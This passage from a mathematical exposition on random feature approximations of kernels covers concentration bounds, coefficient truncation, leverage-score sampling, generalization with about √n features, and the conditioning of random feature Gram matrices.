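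The error can also be smaller when the inputs have a high dimension d. Some features are vectors of the form ψ′(ω, x)x, where ψ′ is a single number and x has length 1. The derivatives of a two-layer network's output with respect to its hidden weights have this form. Each draw of ω then gives d numbers, each with its own weight. Daniely's 2019 paper proves that N such draws are as good as Nd ordinary ones if the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. If the average of (u · x)² is at most R²/d for every unit vector u, the average error is at most RCM/√(Nd). This is because a coefficient vector is nearly perpendicular to most inputs when d is large, so each term of the sum is small. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, R = 1. If all the inputs are the same point, R = √d and the gain disappears.

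### A bound at each point with high probability

A small mean-square error allows large errors at some points or for some draws. The theorem on layer-by-layer training in Daniely's 2026 paper requires the approximation to be accurate at every training point, so the paper also bounds the probability of a large error at each point.

Markov's inequality, applied to the squared error, gives a quick answer:

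P(|f_N(x) − f(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ C²M²/(Nε²).

For C = M = 1, ε = 0.1 and a single point, 10,000 features reduce the failure probability to at most 1%. For 1,000 points, the same guarantee requires 10 million features, because adding up the failure probabilities makes the required N proportional to the number of points. With Hoeffding's inequality, N would grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, but the inequality requires bounded terms.

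Rare, large coefficients can cause occasional large errors. Suppose v(ω) = 100 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, and the features are ±1. Then E[v(ω)²] = 1, so M = 1, while |f(x)| is at most 0.01 everywhere. With 100 features, there is a 99% chance that every coefficient is 0, in which case f_N is 0 and the error is at most 0.01. In most of the remaining cases exactly one coefficient is 100, and f_N is +1 or −1 at every input. The root-mean-square error is about 0.1, as the bound allows, but it comes almost entirely from the 1% chance of an error of about 1. Setting the large coefficient to 0 would avoid these large errors and keep the error within 0.01.

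The narrow Gaussian bump has a milder form of the same problem. In one dimension with β = 1.2τ, its coefficient is about 0.83 exp(0.15(ω/τ)²). The average of the coefficient's square is finite, but the average of its fourth power is infinite. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the expected value of an exponential of the error, and that expected value is infinite here.

Daniely therefore sets every coefficient whose absolute value exceeds a cutoff B to zero. Let v_B(ω) equal v(ω) if |v(ω)| ≤ B and 0 otherwise, and let f_{N,B} be the sample average with v_B in place of v. The error now comes from both sampling and truncation.

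The cutoff shifts the expected value. Wherever |v| > B, |v| is at most v²/B, so the shift is at most

C · E[|v(ω)|; |v(ω)| > B] ≤ C · E[v(ω)²]/B ≤ CM²/B,

where the first average counts only the draws with |v(ω)| > B. Choosing B = 2CM²/ε makes the shift at most ε/2.

The random error must then stay below the other ε/2. Each term of the average lies between −CB and CB, so by Hoeffding's inequality this fails with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε²/(8B²C²)). Substituting the cutoff gives Daniely's lemma:

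P(|f_{N,B}(x) − f(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Nε⁴/(32M⁴C⁴)).

The cutoff must be high enough to keep the shift small, but raising it further would allow larger terms, which would weaken Hoeffding's bound.

The lemma also bounds the weights aᵢ = v_B(ωᵢ)/√N. Each is at most B/√N in absolute value, so the length of a is at most B = 2CM²/ε. This matters for training because the number of steps required by standard guarantees for gradient descent grows with the squared length of the weights it has to find. For C = M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the length is at most 20 for every draw. This bound is pessimistic, since the squared length is the sample average of v_B(ω)², whose expected value is at most M² = 1.

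For 1,000 points and a total failure probability of δ = 0.01, each point may fail with probability 0.00001. The lemma then requires

N ≥ (32M⁴C⁴/ε⁴) ln(2n/δ),

or about 3.9 million features. The number of points now enters only through a logarithm, but the power of 1/ε has risen from two to four. Daniely calls this growth unfortunate. At a single point, the lemma requires 1.7 million features for 99% confidence, far more than the 10,000 from Markov's inequality.

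### Removing the fourth power of ε

The fourth power comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the terms. For ε = 0.1, the terms lie between −20 and 20. If each term were always −20 or 20, with equal probability, its variance would be 400, but the actual variance is at most 1 because large coefficients are rare.

Bernstein's inequality uses this information. If N independent terms have variance at most V and each lies within b of its expected value, their average deviates from its expected value by t or more with probability at most

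2 exp(−Nt²/(2V + 2bt/3)).

Daniely's paper does not apply it to the truncated sum, but the calculation is short. Keep the same cutoff, B = 2CM²/ε.

- The variance is at most C²M², because truncation cannot increase E[v(ω)²].
- The terms lie between −CB and CB, so each is within b = 2CB = 4C²M²/ε of its expected value.
- The allowed random error is t = ε/2, so 2bt/3 = 4C²M²/3.

The large range and the small error cancel, leaving 2V + 2bt/3 ≤ 10C²M²/3. Therefore

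P(|f_{N,B}(x) − f(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−3Nε²/(40C²M²)).

The approximation and its weights are the same as before. The new bound on the failure probability is better whenever ε is below about 1.5CM. This covers every useful case, because |f(x)| never exceeds CM and the zero function therefore has error at most CM.

For 1,000 points, the requirement falls from 3.9 million to about 16,300. The table compares the bounds for C = M = 1, ε = 0.1 and, for the probabilistic bounds, δ = 0.01.

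| Guarantee | Features needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error at most ε | C²M²/ε² | 100 |
| Error at most ε at all 1,000 points, by Markov's inequality | nC²M²/(δε²) | 10 million |
| The same, by truncation and Hoeffding's inequality | (32C⁴M⁴/ε⁴) ln(2n/δ) | 3.9 million |
| The same, by truncation and Bernstein's inequality | (40C²M²/(3ε²)) ln(2n/δ) | 16,300 |
| The same, if no coefficient exceeds 1 | (2C²/ε²) ln(2n/δ) | 2,440 |

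At ε = 0.01, the two truncation bounds differ by a factor of 24,000. The difference also affects results that use the lemma. The fourth power of a norm bound reappears in the network width required by Daniely's theorem on layer-by-layer training. Daniely says the paper's bounds are likely far from optimal.

The remaining factor 1/ε² cannot be improved for these weights. In the example with random planes and f(x) = x₀ · x, the correct value at an x perpendicular to x₀ is 0. The sampled value there has a standard deviation of exactly 1.25/√N, so reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 157 features.

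Even the sharper bound does not show that a modest number of features can fit arbitrary labels. If n points are so far apart that K is close to the identity matrix, a function with values ±1 at all of them has a squared norm of about n. The bound then requires far more features than data points. Proving an exact fit requires a different argument, based on the smallest eigenvalue of K_N.

### Functions with bounded coefficients

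Rahimi and Recht avoided truncation in 2008 by considering a smaller class of functions. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* assumes features of size at most 1 and functions whose coefficients satisfy |v(ω)| ≤ B for every ω, not just on average. For any distribution of inputs, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ some choice of weights achieves a root-mean-square error of at most

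(B/√N)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 1,630 features guarantee an error of 0.1.

The proof treats each sampled function v(ωᵢ)ψ(ωᵢ, ·) as a vector whose squared length is the average of the function's square over the inputs. Each vector has length at most B. By the variance calculation above, the expected distance between the average of these vectors and f is at most B/√N. Replacing one draw changes this distance by at most 2B/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity that depends so little on each independent draw rarely exceeds its expected value by much, which gives the term containing the logarithm.

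Maurey and others had earlier obtained the same 1/√N rate by random sampling, but they used the target function to decide which parameters to sample. A learning algorithm does not know the target, so it could not do this. Rahimi and Recht instead sample the features from a distribution chosen in advance, so only the weights depend on the target.

The restriction on coefficients excludes many functions. For waves, the class contains only functions whose Fourier transform is at most B times the density the frequencies are drawn from. Among the Gaussian bumps above, a bump wider than the kernel is in the class with B = (τ/β)^d. For β = 0.8τ and d = 10, B is 9.3, although the norm is only 1.4. A bump even slightly narrower than the kernel has unbounded coefficients, so it is not in the class for any B, although it is still in the kernel space if β < √2·τ.

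Truncating the coefficients of f at B connects the two approaches, because it produces a function in Rahimi and Recht's class that is within CM²/B of f at every input. Every function in the kernel space can therefore be approximated by one with bounded coefficients, but a closer approximation may require a larger B.

Bounded coefficients also lead to guarantees over a whole region. Boffi and colleagues need these for adaptive control, in which a controller learns an unknown force while the system is running and has to be accurate wherever the system goes. Extending another result of Rahimi and Recht from 2008, they bound the largest error over all inputs of length at most r. For shifted-cosine features of the Gaussian kernel, the bound is of order

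(B/√N)(1 + rτ√d + √ln(2/δ)).

With their constants, d = 10, r = τ = B = 1 and δ = 0.01, an error of at most 0.1 everywhere requires about 91,000 features, while the same error bound at one fixed input requires about 2,100. When Boffi and colleagues simulated a five-dimensional system, tracking improved steadily with more features, but the exact kernel was still several orders of magnitude better than any number of features they tried.

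Rahimi and Recht's main theorem concerns prediction on new data. For a class of loss functions that includes the hinge loss of support vector machines, it says that a model fitted to n examples with N random features has an expected loss on new data within order

B(1/√n + 1/√N)√ln(1/δ)

of the best function in the class. The theorem requires the fitted weights to obey a limit based on B, but Rahimi and Recht ignored the limit in practice. In 500 fits to the Adult data, the largest weight shrank fast enough as N grew for a single fixed B to cover all of them.

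*Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2017) concludes from this theorem that, in the worst case, matching an exact kernel model could take as many features as training points. In the paper's experiments, about 25,000 features often performed well with between 2 million and 16 million training points. The theorem compares only with functions whose coefficients are bounded by B, although the paper describes it as a comparison with the best exact kernel model.

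### One function, fixed before the draw

The pointwise bounds above hold with high probability over only the draw of the features, for a function f and a set of inputs fixed beforehand. The draws that fail can differ from one function to another, so the bounds do not guarantee that a single draw works for every function of norm at most M.

Approximating a finite list of functions requires relatively few extra features, because the functions' failure probabilities can be added up. For 1,000 functions at 1,000 points each, the sharper bound requires about 25,500 features, compared with 16,300 for one function. Extending the bound to all the infinitely many functions with norm at most M requires the kernel's eigenvalues, which a later section discusses. Rahimi and Recht explain that their result does not conflict with known limits on approximation by fixed sets of functions, because it does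 not guarantee an approximation of every function in the class at once.

A function chosen after the features are drawn can be harder to approximate. For inputs on a circle and the ±1 features again, the N random lines through the centre divide the circle into 2N arcs, at least one of which spans an angle of π/N or more. All the features are constant inside this arc, so every random feature model gives the same value at two points x and y near its ends. The kernel is 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the points, so a function of norm M can differ between them by almost 2M/√N. Every model then has an error of almost M/√N at one of the two points. For N = 1,000 and M = 1.25, this is about 0.04.

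The linear function x₀ · x, fixed in advance, is easier to approximate. Its norm is at most 1.25, so with 1,000 random lines the sampled weights v(ωᵢ)/√N have a typical error of up to 0.04. The best weights typically keep the error below about 0.012 everywhere on the circle. The sampled weights are enough to prove that good weights exist, but training can find better ones.

For this reason, a guarantee for one fixed function is often enough to analyse training. In ridge regression, the fitted weights do at least as well on the training objective as the sampled weights for any function f in the kernel space. Averaged over the draw, the squared error of the sampled model at a training point is at most (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + C²‖f‖²/N. If v is the shortest coefficient function, the average squared length of the untruncated weights is ‖f‖². The average minimum of the training objective is therefore at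 most

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ + C²/N)‖f‖².

This holds for every f, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side. On average, N random features with penalty λ therefore reach a training objective at least as low as the exact kernel does with penalty λ + C²/N. With C = 1 and N = 1,000, the penalty increases by 0.001.

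## How the kernel's eigenvalues set the number of features needed

The bounds in the previous section apply to functions fixed before the features are drawn. A stronger guarantee is that, with high probability, a single draw of features approximates every function in the unit ball of the kernel space (every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1) with small root-mean-square error over the input distribution. For functions of norm up to M, the error bound is M times as large. The number of features needed for this guarantee depends on how many substantially different functions the unit ball contains, which the kernel's eigenvalues measure.

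### The integral operator and its eigenvalues

Multiplying a vector of function values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) by K/n replaces the value at xᵢ by the average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ)f(xⱼ) over the data. With unlimited data, this becomes the kernel's integral operator,

(Lf)(x) = E[k(x, y) f(y)],

where the average is over a random input y. Its eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … satisfy Leⱼ = μⱼeⱼ, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … that add up to the average of k(x, x). Each eigenfunction has an average square of 1, and the product of two different ones averages to 0. A function f = Σ cⱼeⱼ therefore has average square Σ cⱼ², while its squared kernel norm is Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ. The unit ball is an ellipsoid that extends a distance √μⱼ in the direction of eⱼ.

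For example, take inputs spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the kernel

k(x, y) = π²(min(x, y) − xy).

The eigenfunctions are √2 sin(πjx), with eigenvalues 1/j². The kernel space contains functions that are zero at both ends of the interval, and the norm of f is its root-mean-square slope divided by π.

The eigenvalues set a lower bound on the worst-case error of any N features. The first N + 1 eigenfunctions span a space of dimension N + 1, so it contains some function g of norm 1 that is perpendicular to all N features. The best approximation to g is zero, so the error is the size of g, which is at least √μ_{N+1}. Using the first N eigenfunctions as features achieves this bound, which in the example is 1/(N + 1). Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, proves a similar lower bound, with an extra logarithm, for features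 and weights of limited size.

How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on the kernel, the distribution of inputs and often the dimension d. According to Bach, they fall geometrically for the Gaussian kernel if the inputs rarely lie far from the centre. For kernels whose spaces consist of functions with p square-integrable derivatives, the jth eigenvalue falls as j^(−2p/d). With p = 2, the smallest possible error with N features is of order 1/N² in one dimension and 1/N^(2/3) in three. An error of 0.01 requires on the order of 10 features in one dimension and 1,000 in three.

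### Effective dimension

The effective dimension counts the directions that matter when the ridge penalty is λ:

D(λ) = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension when μⱼ is much larger than λ, and almost 0 when μⱼ is much smaller. Each term is also the fraction of a function's component along eⱼ that ridge regression keeps. In the earlier example with two nearby points and nλ = 0.1, the fit kept 0.95 of one pattern of labels and 0.09 of the other, so the effective dimension of that dataset is their sum, 1.04.

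For eigenvalues 1/j², each term is 1/(1 + λj²). With λ = 0.01, the first term is 0.99, the tenth is 0.5 and the thirtieth is 0.1. The whole sum has a closed form,

D(λ) = (π/(2√λ)) coth(π/√λ) − 1/2,

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, which is practically 1 here. This gives 15.2 for λ = 0.01 and 156.6 for λ = 0.0001, so D(λ) grows as 1/√λ. If the eigenvalues halve at each step instead, D(0.0001) is only about 13.

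### One draw for the whole unit ball

Bach shows that a number of features close to the effective dimension is enough, up to a constant and a logarithm, if the features come from the right distribution. Suppose that we draw ω with a density q(ω) relative to its original distribution and divide each feature by √q(ω), which keeps the average of k_N equal to k. Define the leverage score of ω as

ℓ(ω) = Σⱼ ⟨ψ(ω, ·), eⱼ⟩²/(μⱼ + λ),

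where the inner product is an average over inputs. A feature has a high score if much of it lies in directions with small eigenvalues, which few other features cover. Let D_max be the largest value of ℓ(ω)/q(ω). If

N ≥ 5 D_max ln(16 D_max/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 has an approximation with mean squared error at most 4λ and a weight vector of length at most 2.

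The proof chooses the weights for each f by ridge regression on f itself. Let L_N be the integral operator of k_N. The mean squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights then equals

λ⟨f, (L_N + λI)⁻¹f⟩.

If L_N + λI is at least a quarter of L + λI in every direction, this is at most 4λ⟨f, (L + λI)⁻¹f⟩. The inner product equals Σ cⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ), which is at most ‖f‖², so both parts of the theorem follow. The condition on L_N involves only the features, so a draw that meets it works for every f at once. A version of Bernstein's inequality for operators shows that most draws meet it. That inequality depends on the largest contribution a single feature can make, which D_max measures.

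The average leverage score under the original distribution is D(λ), because ⟨ψ(ω, ·), eⱼ⟩² averages to μⱼ. The best density is q(ω) = ℓ(ω)/D(λ), which makes the ratio ℓ(ω)/q(ω) equal to D(λ) for every ω. Sampling from the original distribution corresponds to q = 1, in which case D_max can be as large as C²/λ.

Sampling from the original distribution can produce many redundant features. In the wave example, the features can be the eigenfunctions themselves, with wave j drawn with probability 0.61/j² and scaled so that the products average to k. About 61% of the draws are then wave 1 and only 0.6% are wave 10, but repeating a wave adds nothing to the set of functions the model can represent. Leverage-score sampling with λ = 0.01 draws wave 1 with probability 6.5% and wave 10 with probability 3.3%.

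In this example, an error of at most 0.02 over the whole unit ball requires all of the first 49 waves, so we can calculate the number of draws directly. The table compares these numbers with Bach's guarantee for δ = 0.01. The direct calculation ignores the limit on the weights.

| Largest error allowed | Waves needed | Draws, leverage scores | Draws, original distribution | Guarantee, leverage scores | Guarantee, original distribution |
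|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 96 | 120 | 770 | 10,300 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 1,500 | 23,500 | 9,700 | 1.4 million |

The guarantees are pessimistic, especially for sampling from the original distribution. Sampling by leverage scores makes little difference at low accuracy, but at high accuracy it reduces the number of draws by a factor of about 16. For eigenvalues 1/j², the approximation error in Bach's result falls as 1/N, up to a logarithm. This is faster than the 1/√N rate for approximating one function with sampled weights, because Bach fits the weights.

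### Estimating leverage scores

Sampling by leverage scores is difficult in practice because the scores depend on L, and therefore on the unknown distribution of inputs. They also depend on λ, so a smaller target error may require a new draw. For the Gaussian kernel, *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) gives a substitute distribution that is easy to sample, but its bound grows exponentially with d, which limits it to low dimensions.

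Bach proposes estimating the scores from a large pool of P features drawn from the original distribution:

1. Compute the P-by-P matrix G whose entries are the average products of two features over the inputs, divided by P.
2. Score feature i by the i-th diagonal entry of G(G + λI)⁻¹.
3. Draw N features from the pool with probabilities proportional to their scores.

In *On Sampling Random Features From Empirical Leverage Scores*, Shahrampour and Kolouri (2019) analysed this procedure with averages over the training data in step 1. They tested it on four datasets with up to 46,000 training examples, using up to 100 features and a pool ten times as large. Over 50 repetitions, it had lower average test error than plain sampling. Keeping the N highest-scoring features instead of sampling reduced the error further, although this changes the kernel.

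The scores use no labels, so they can be computed from unlabelled data. With all n training inputs, scoring a pool of 10N features takes order 100nN² time, which is a hundred times as long as the regression on N features and about as long as a regression on all 10N. The main benefit is therefore a smaller model that predicts faster, unless a faster approximation of the scores is available. *Towards A Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (2018) proposes such an approximation and also extends guarantees for both kinds of sampling to support vector machines and logistic regression.

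### Very smooth functions

The error can fall much faster when the target function is smooth. Numerical analysts solve differential equations with random features, using least squares to fit the weights so that the equation holds at chosen points. In experiments, this random feature method often shows spectral convergence, meaning that the error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/N.

In *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in One Dimension*, Ming and Yu (2025) proved such rates for sine and cosine features. For analytic functions, which have convergent power series, the expected error falls as exp(−κN) for some constant κ. For functions with p derivatives, it falls as N^(−p). The frequencies can come from ordinary distributions, such as the Gaussian or the uniform, but their spread must grow in proportion to N.

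In September 2026, Ming and Yu extended the theory to several dimensions in *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions*. They prove errors of order N^(−p/d) for functions with p derivatives and exp(−cN^(1/d)) for analytic functions, with N replaced by N/ln(N/δ) in both. With high probability, one random draw of features works for every function in the class, and the weights that approximate a function also approximate its derivatives, as differential equations require. Squaring an exponentially small error takes twice as many features in one dimension, where the error is exp(−κN), but about eight times as many in three. The multidimensional results also assume leverage-score sampling, which the one-dimensional results do not.

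The same smoothness makes the equations for the weights badly conditioned. If a few waves can closely approximate all the others, the columns of the feature matrix are almost linearly dependent. For frequencies between 0 and S and inputs between −R and R, the 2025 paper bounds the m-th singular value of this matrix, the square root of an eigenvalue of its Gram matrix, by a constant times

√(nN) (SR)^(m−3)/(m − 3)!.

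With SR = 5 and m = 40, the factor after the square root is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for standard 16-digit arithmetic to resolve. Good weights still exist, but a computer may not find them accurately. Splitting the domain into small patches, each with its own features, slows this decay.

### Predicting new data with about √n features

In prediction, the labels are noisy and the aim is low error on new inputs. The theorem of Rahimi and Recht in the previous section has an error of order 1/√n + 1/√N, which suggests that N must be as large as n to avoid losing accuracy. Rudi and Rosasco (2018), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that ridge regression needs far fewer. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

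- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels are bounded.
- The features are continuous and bounded by C. This excludes step functions, and also ReLU units with Gaussian weights, but not ReLU units with weight vectors of fixed length and bounded inputs.
- Some function f* in the kernel space has the lowest expected squared error of all functions in the space.

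Set λ = 1/√n and draw

N = c₀ √n ln(108C²√n/δ)

features from the original distribution. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared error on new data exceeds that of f* by at most c₁ ln²(18/δ)/√n. The constants c₀ and c₁ do not depend on n or δ. Exact kernel ridge regression has the same rate, and no method can improve on it without further assumptions.

A rough calculation explains why the number of features grows like √n. Even with the exact kernel, ridge regression has two sources of error. Shrinking the fit adds at most λ‖f*‖². Label noise with variance V adds about V·D(λ)/n, because the fit estimates roughly D(λ) numbers from n labels. Since D(λ) is at most C²/λ, choosing λ = 1/√n makes both terms of order 1/√n. Approximating f* more accurately than this would help little. By Bach's theorem, about C²/λ = C²√n features, times a logarithm, are enough for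 a squared error of order λ, even without leverage scores. Rudi and Rosasco also prove that the fit finds good enough weights from noisy labels.

Fitting arbitrary labels exactly takes at least n features, but regularized prediction can use fewer because it does not attempt an exact fit. With eigenvalues 1/j² and n = 10,000, λ is 0.01 and the effective dimension is about 15. Even the exact kernel method makes little use of the remaining directions, where the labels reflect noise more than f*, so random features can represent those directions poorly with little loss of accuracy.

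Up to logarithms, the time falls from order n³ to n² and the memory from n² to n√n. For 100,000 points, suppose √n ln n ≈ 3,640 features are enough. The feature matrix then takes 2.9 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the kernel matrix, and the regression takes about 10¹² operations instead of 10¹⁵. The theorem determines how N grows with n, but the right number for a particular dataset also depends on the constant.

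The assumption about f* also hides the bound's dependence on ‖f*‖. For the narrow Gaussian bump in 100 dimensions, ‖f*‖² was about 47,000. With a million examples, λ is 0.001, so λ‖f*‖² is about 47. This bound is useless because the function never exceeds 1.

### Faster learning can need more features

If the eigenvalues fall quickly, a smaller λ gives faster learning, but the original distribution may then need more than √n features. Rudi and Rosasco describe the eigenvalues by a number γ between 0 and 1, with μⱼ falling as j^(−1/γ), and the smoothness of f* by a number r between 1/2 and 1. The condition on f* is that Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ^(2r) is finite. With r = 1/2, this only says that f* is in the kernel space. In the example with waves, r = 1 requires a square-integrable second derivative. Up to constants and logarithms, λ = n^(−1/(2r+γ)) gives an excess error of n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), using

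N = n^((1+γ(2r−1))/(2r+γ))

features from the original distribution. The table gives these values for a million examples, leaving out the constants and logarithms.

| Assumptions | λ | Excess error | Features, original distribution | Features, leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic theorem (γ = 1, r = 1/2) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eigenvalues 1/j² (γ = 1/2, r = 1/2) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |
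| Eigenvalues 1/j² and smoother f* (γ = 1/2, r = 1) | 0.004 | 0.000016 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Leverage scores help most in the second case, where λ is smallest. In the third, the theorem gives them no advantage.

Rudi and Rosasco tested the predicted growth rates on a one-dimensional spline kernel with features well matched to the inputs. For n between 1,000 and 10,000, they increased N until the excess error was within 5% of the exact kernel's. Over 100 repetitions, N grew as the theory predicted, to within one standard deviation, but they do not prove that fewer features would fail.

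Another approximation, the Nyström method, builds its features from the functions k(·, xᵢ) at a random subset of the training points. Rudi and Rosasco find that it needs about as many features as random sampling in the first case of the table, but fewer in the third, where their formula gives about 250 instead of 4,000.

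## How the number of features affects conditioning

Without a ridge penalty, an exact and stable fit to arbitrary labels requires the smallest eigenvalue of K_N to be well above zero. This eigenvalue is zero when there are fewer than n features, and it approaches λmin(K), often slowly, as the number of features grows.

### The Gram matrix as an average

Collect the values of the i-th feature at all the data points in a vector

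zᵢ = (ψ(ωᵢ, x₁), …, ψ(ωᵢ, xₙ)).

The n-by-n matrix zᵢzᵢᵀ, which holds the products of its entries, has rank one, and its average over ωᵢ is K. The approximate Gram matrix is an average of N independent matrices of this kind:

K_N = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

For any vector c, cᵀK_N c is the average of (c · zᵢ)², so it is zero exactly when c is perpendicular to every zᵢ. If N is below n, some nonzero c is perpendicular to all N vectors, so K_N is singular. If the labels are proportional to such a c, the best fit is zero at every training point. If the labels are pure noise, N linearly independent features fit a fraction N/n of the labels' squared length on average, so 100 features fit 10% of the noise in 1,000 labels. In the sine-cosine version, each frequency supplies two vectors, so the threshold is 2N = n instead of N = n.

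Having more features than points does not guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue of K_N is well above zero. For example, suppose two points are 1.8 degrees apart and the features are ±1, depending on which side of a random plane a point lies. A random plane separates the points with probability 0.01, and K has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. The smallest eigenvalue of K_N is twice the fraction of planes that separate the points. With ten planes, five times the number of points, there is a 90% chance that none separates them and K_N is singular. Reducing this chance to about 1% takes 458 planes. The required number grows as 1/λmin(K), because the features that distinguish the two points are rare.

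### How many features preserve the smallest eigenvalue

The matrix Chernoff inequality turns this into a general bound. Tropp (2014), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, states it for a sum Y of independent, random, positive semidefinite n-by-n matrices Xᵢ whose eigenvalues never exceed L. If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of Y, then for t between 0 and 1

P(λmin(Y) ≤ tμ) ≤ n exp(−(1 − t)²μ/(2L)).

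For random features, Xᵢ = zᵢzᵢᵀ/N and μ = λmin(K). The only nonzero eigenvalue of Xᵢ is ‖zᵢ‖²/N, which is at most C²n/N. Setting t = 1/2 gives a failure probability of at most n exp(−Nλmin(K)/(8C²n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, K_N therefore keeps at least half of the exact kernel's smallest eigenvalue once

N ≥ 8C² (n/λmin(K)) ln(n/δ).

For C = 1, 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 92,000 features if λmin(K) = 1 and 18 million if λmin(K) = 0.005. Storing 18 million features for 1,000 points takes about 147 gigabytes, while the exact matrix K takes 8 megabytes. The bound is therefore useful mainly in proofs about very wide networks, not for saving computation.

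The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality, but with matrices in the exponent. The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors and the exponentials of the eigenvalues. For u > 0, exp(−uλmin(Y)) is one of the n eigenvalues of exp(−uY), so it is at most their sum, the trace. The exponential of a sum of matrices does not generally split into factors unless the matrices commute, but a theorem of Lieb provides a substitute:

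E[tr exp(−uY)] ≤ tr exp(Σᵢ ln E[exp(−uXᵢ)]).

Between 0 and L, the curve exp(−ux) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so the right-hand side is at most n exp(−(1 − exp(−uL))μ/L). If we choose u so that exp(−uL) = t, Markov's inequality then gives a slightly stronger bound than the one above.

An example in Tropp shows that the logarithm is sometimes necessary. Suppose each feature is √n at one data point, chosen at random, and 0 at the others. Then K is the identity matrix, and K_N is invertible only if every point is chosen at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem. For 1,000 points, it takes about 11,500 draws to choose every point with 99% confidence. The stronger form of the Chernoff bound requires about the same number to guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

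Typical features are less extreme. If the features' values at different points are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, K is again the identity. For large n and N > n, random matrix theory puts the smallest eigenvalue of K_N close to

(1 − √(n/N))².

Keeping half of λmin(K) then takes about 11,700 features for 1,000 points, an eighth of the guarantee.

Besides bounding the smallest eigenvalue, the same N keeps cᵀK_N c at least half as large as cᵀKc for every vector c. This follows from applying the Chernoff inequality to K^(−1/2) K_N K^(−1/2), whose average is the identity. The largest eigenvalue of a single term is now zᵢᵀK⁻¹zᵢ/N, which is C²n/(Nλmin(K)) in the worst case but n/N on average. Sampling features in proportion to zᵢᵀK⁻¹zᵢ, and rescaling them to keep the average equal to K, would reduce the required N to 8n ln(n/δ), whatever the value of λmin(K). In the example with 18 million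 features, 92,000 would be enough. The quantities zᵢᵀK⁻¹zᵢ are the leverage scores of the previous section without regularization. Computing them requires K⁻¹, which is as hard as solving the original problem.

### Why a bound on the error is not enough

Another way to protect the smallest eigenvalue is to bound ‖K_N − K‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error. The matrix Bernstein inequality does this. For features of size at most 1, it gives

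P(‖K_N − K‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−Nt²/(2n(‖K‖ + t/3))),

where ‖K‖ is the largest eigenvalue of K.

Random features approximate the large eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K well. Suppose that K has 1,000 points and a largest eigenvalue of 100. About 25,000 features keep the error below 10 with probability 99%. The earlier Hoeffding bound requires 368,000 features to keep the error below 10, because it makes every entry accurate to within 0.01. Tropp expresses the number of features in terms of the intrinsic dimension, which is n/‖K‖ = 10 here if k(x, x) = 1. An average error of about ε‖K‖ requires roughly (2/ε²) ln(2n) times the intrinsic dimension.

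For the smallest eigenvalue, the error has to stay below λmin(K)/2. The Bernstein bound then requires about

8 (n/λmin(K)) (‖K‖/λmin(K)) ln(2n/δ)

features, which is more than the Chernoff bound by roughly the condition number of K. If λmin(K) = 0.005 in the same example, the requirement is 390 billion instead of 18 million. The Bernstein bound allows the error to be equally large in every direction. The Chernoff bound uses the fact that each zᵢzᵢᵀ is positive semidefinite, so no feature can cancel what another contributes.

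### Conditioning collapses when N = n

In the model with independent feature values, K_N has N nonzero eigenvalues when N is below n, and their spread determines how stable the least-squares weights are. The table shows what happens near the threshold, with approximate values for n = 1,000. These come from the formula above and the corresponding one for the largest eigenvalue, (1 + √(n/N))². At N = n, the formula above gives 0, so the table uses a typical value for Gaussian matrices instead.

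| Features N | Smallest eigenvalue of K_N | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest nonzero one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 0 | 34 |
| 900 | 0 | 1,440 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000003 | over 10 million |
| 1,100 | 0.002 | 1,760 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 3.7 |

The exact kernel matrix K is the identity in every case, so its condition number is 1. The random-feature approximation is poorly conditioned only because it has about as many features as data points.

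Chen and Schaeffer (2021), in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, proved a similar pattern for complex waves exp(iω · x) with complex weights, for which the threshold is N = n. The coordinates of the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation ν, and those of the frequencies have standard deviation τ. Let

Q = (1 + 4τ²ν²)^(d/4).

For two independent inputs, the root-mean-square value of the kernel is exactly 1/Q, so a large Q means that different inputs have almost no similarity. The theorem has three parts, of which the first two hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

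- **N well above n.** If N ≥ (4/η²) n ln(2n/δ) and Q ≥ n/(η√δ), every eigenvalue of K_N is within 3η of 1.
- **N well below n.** If the same conditions hold with N and n exchanged, the N nonzero eigenvalues of K_N, multiplied by N/n, are within 3η of 1.
- **N = n.** The average smallest eigenvalue is at most 1/n + 1/Q, while the average largest eigenvalue is at least 2 − 1/n.

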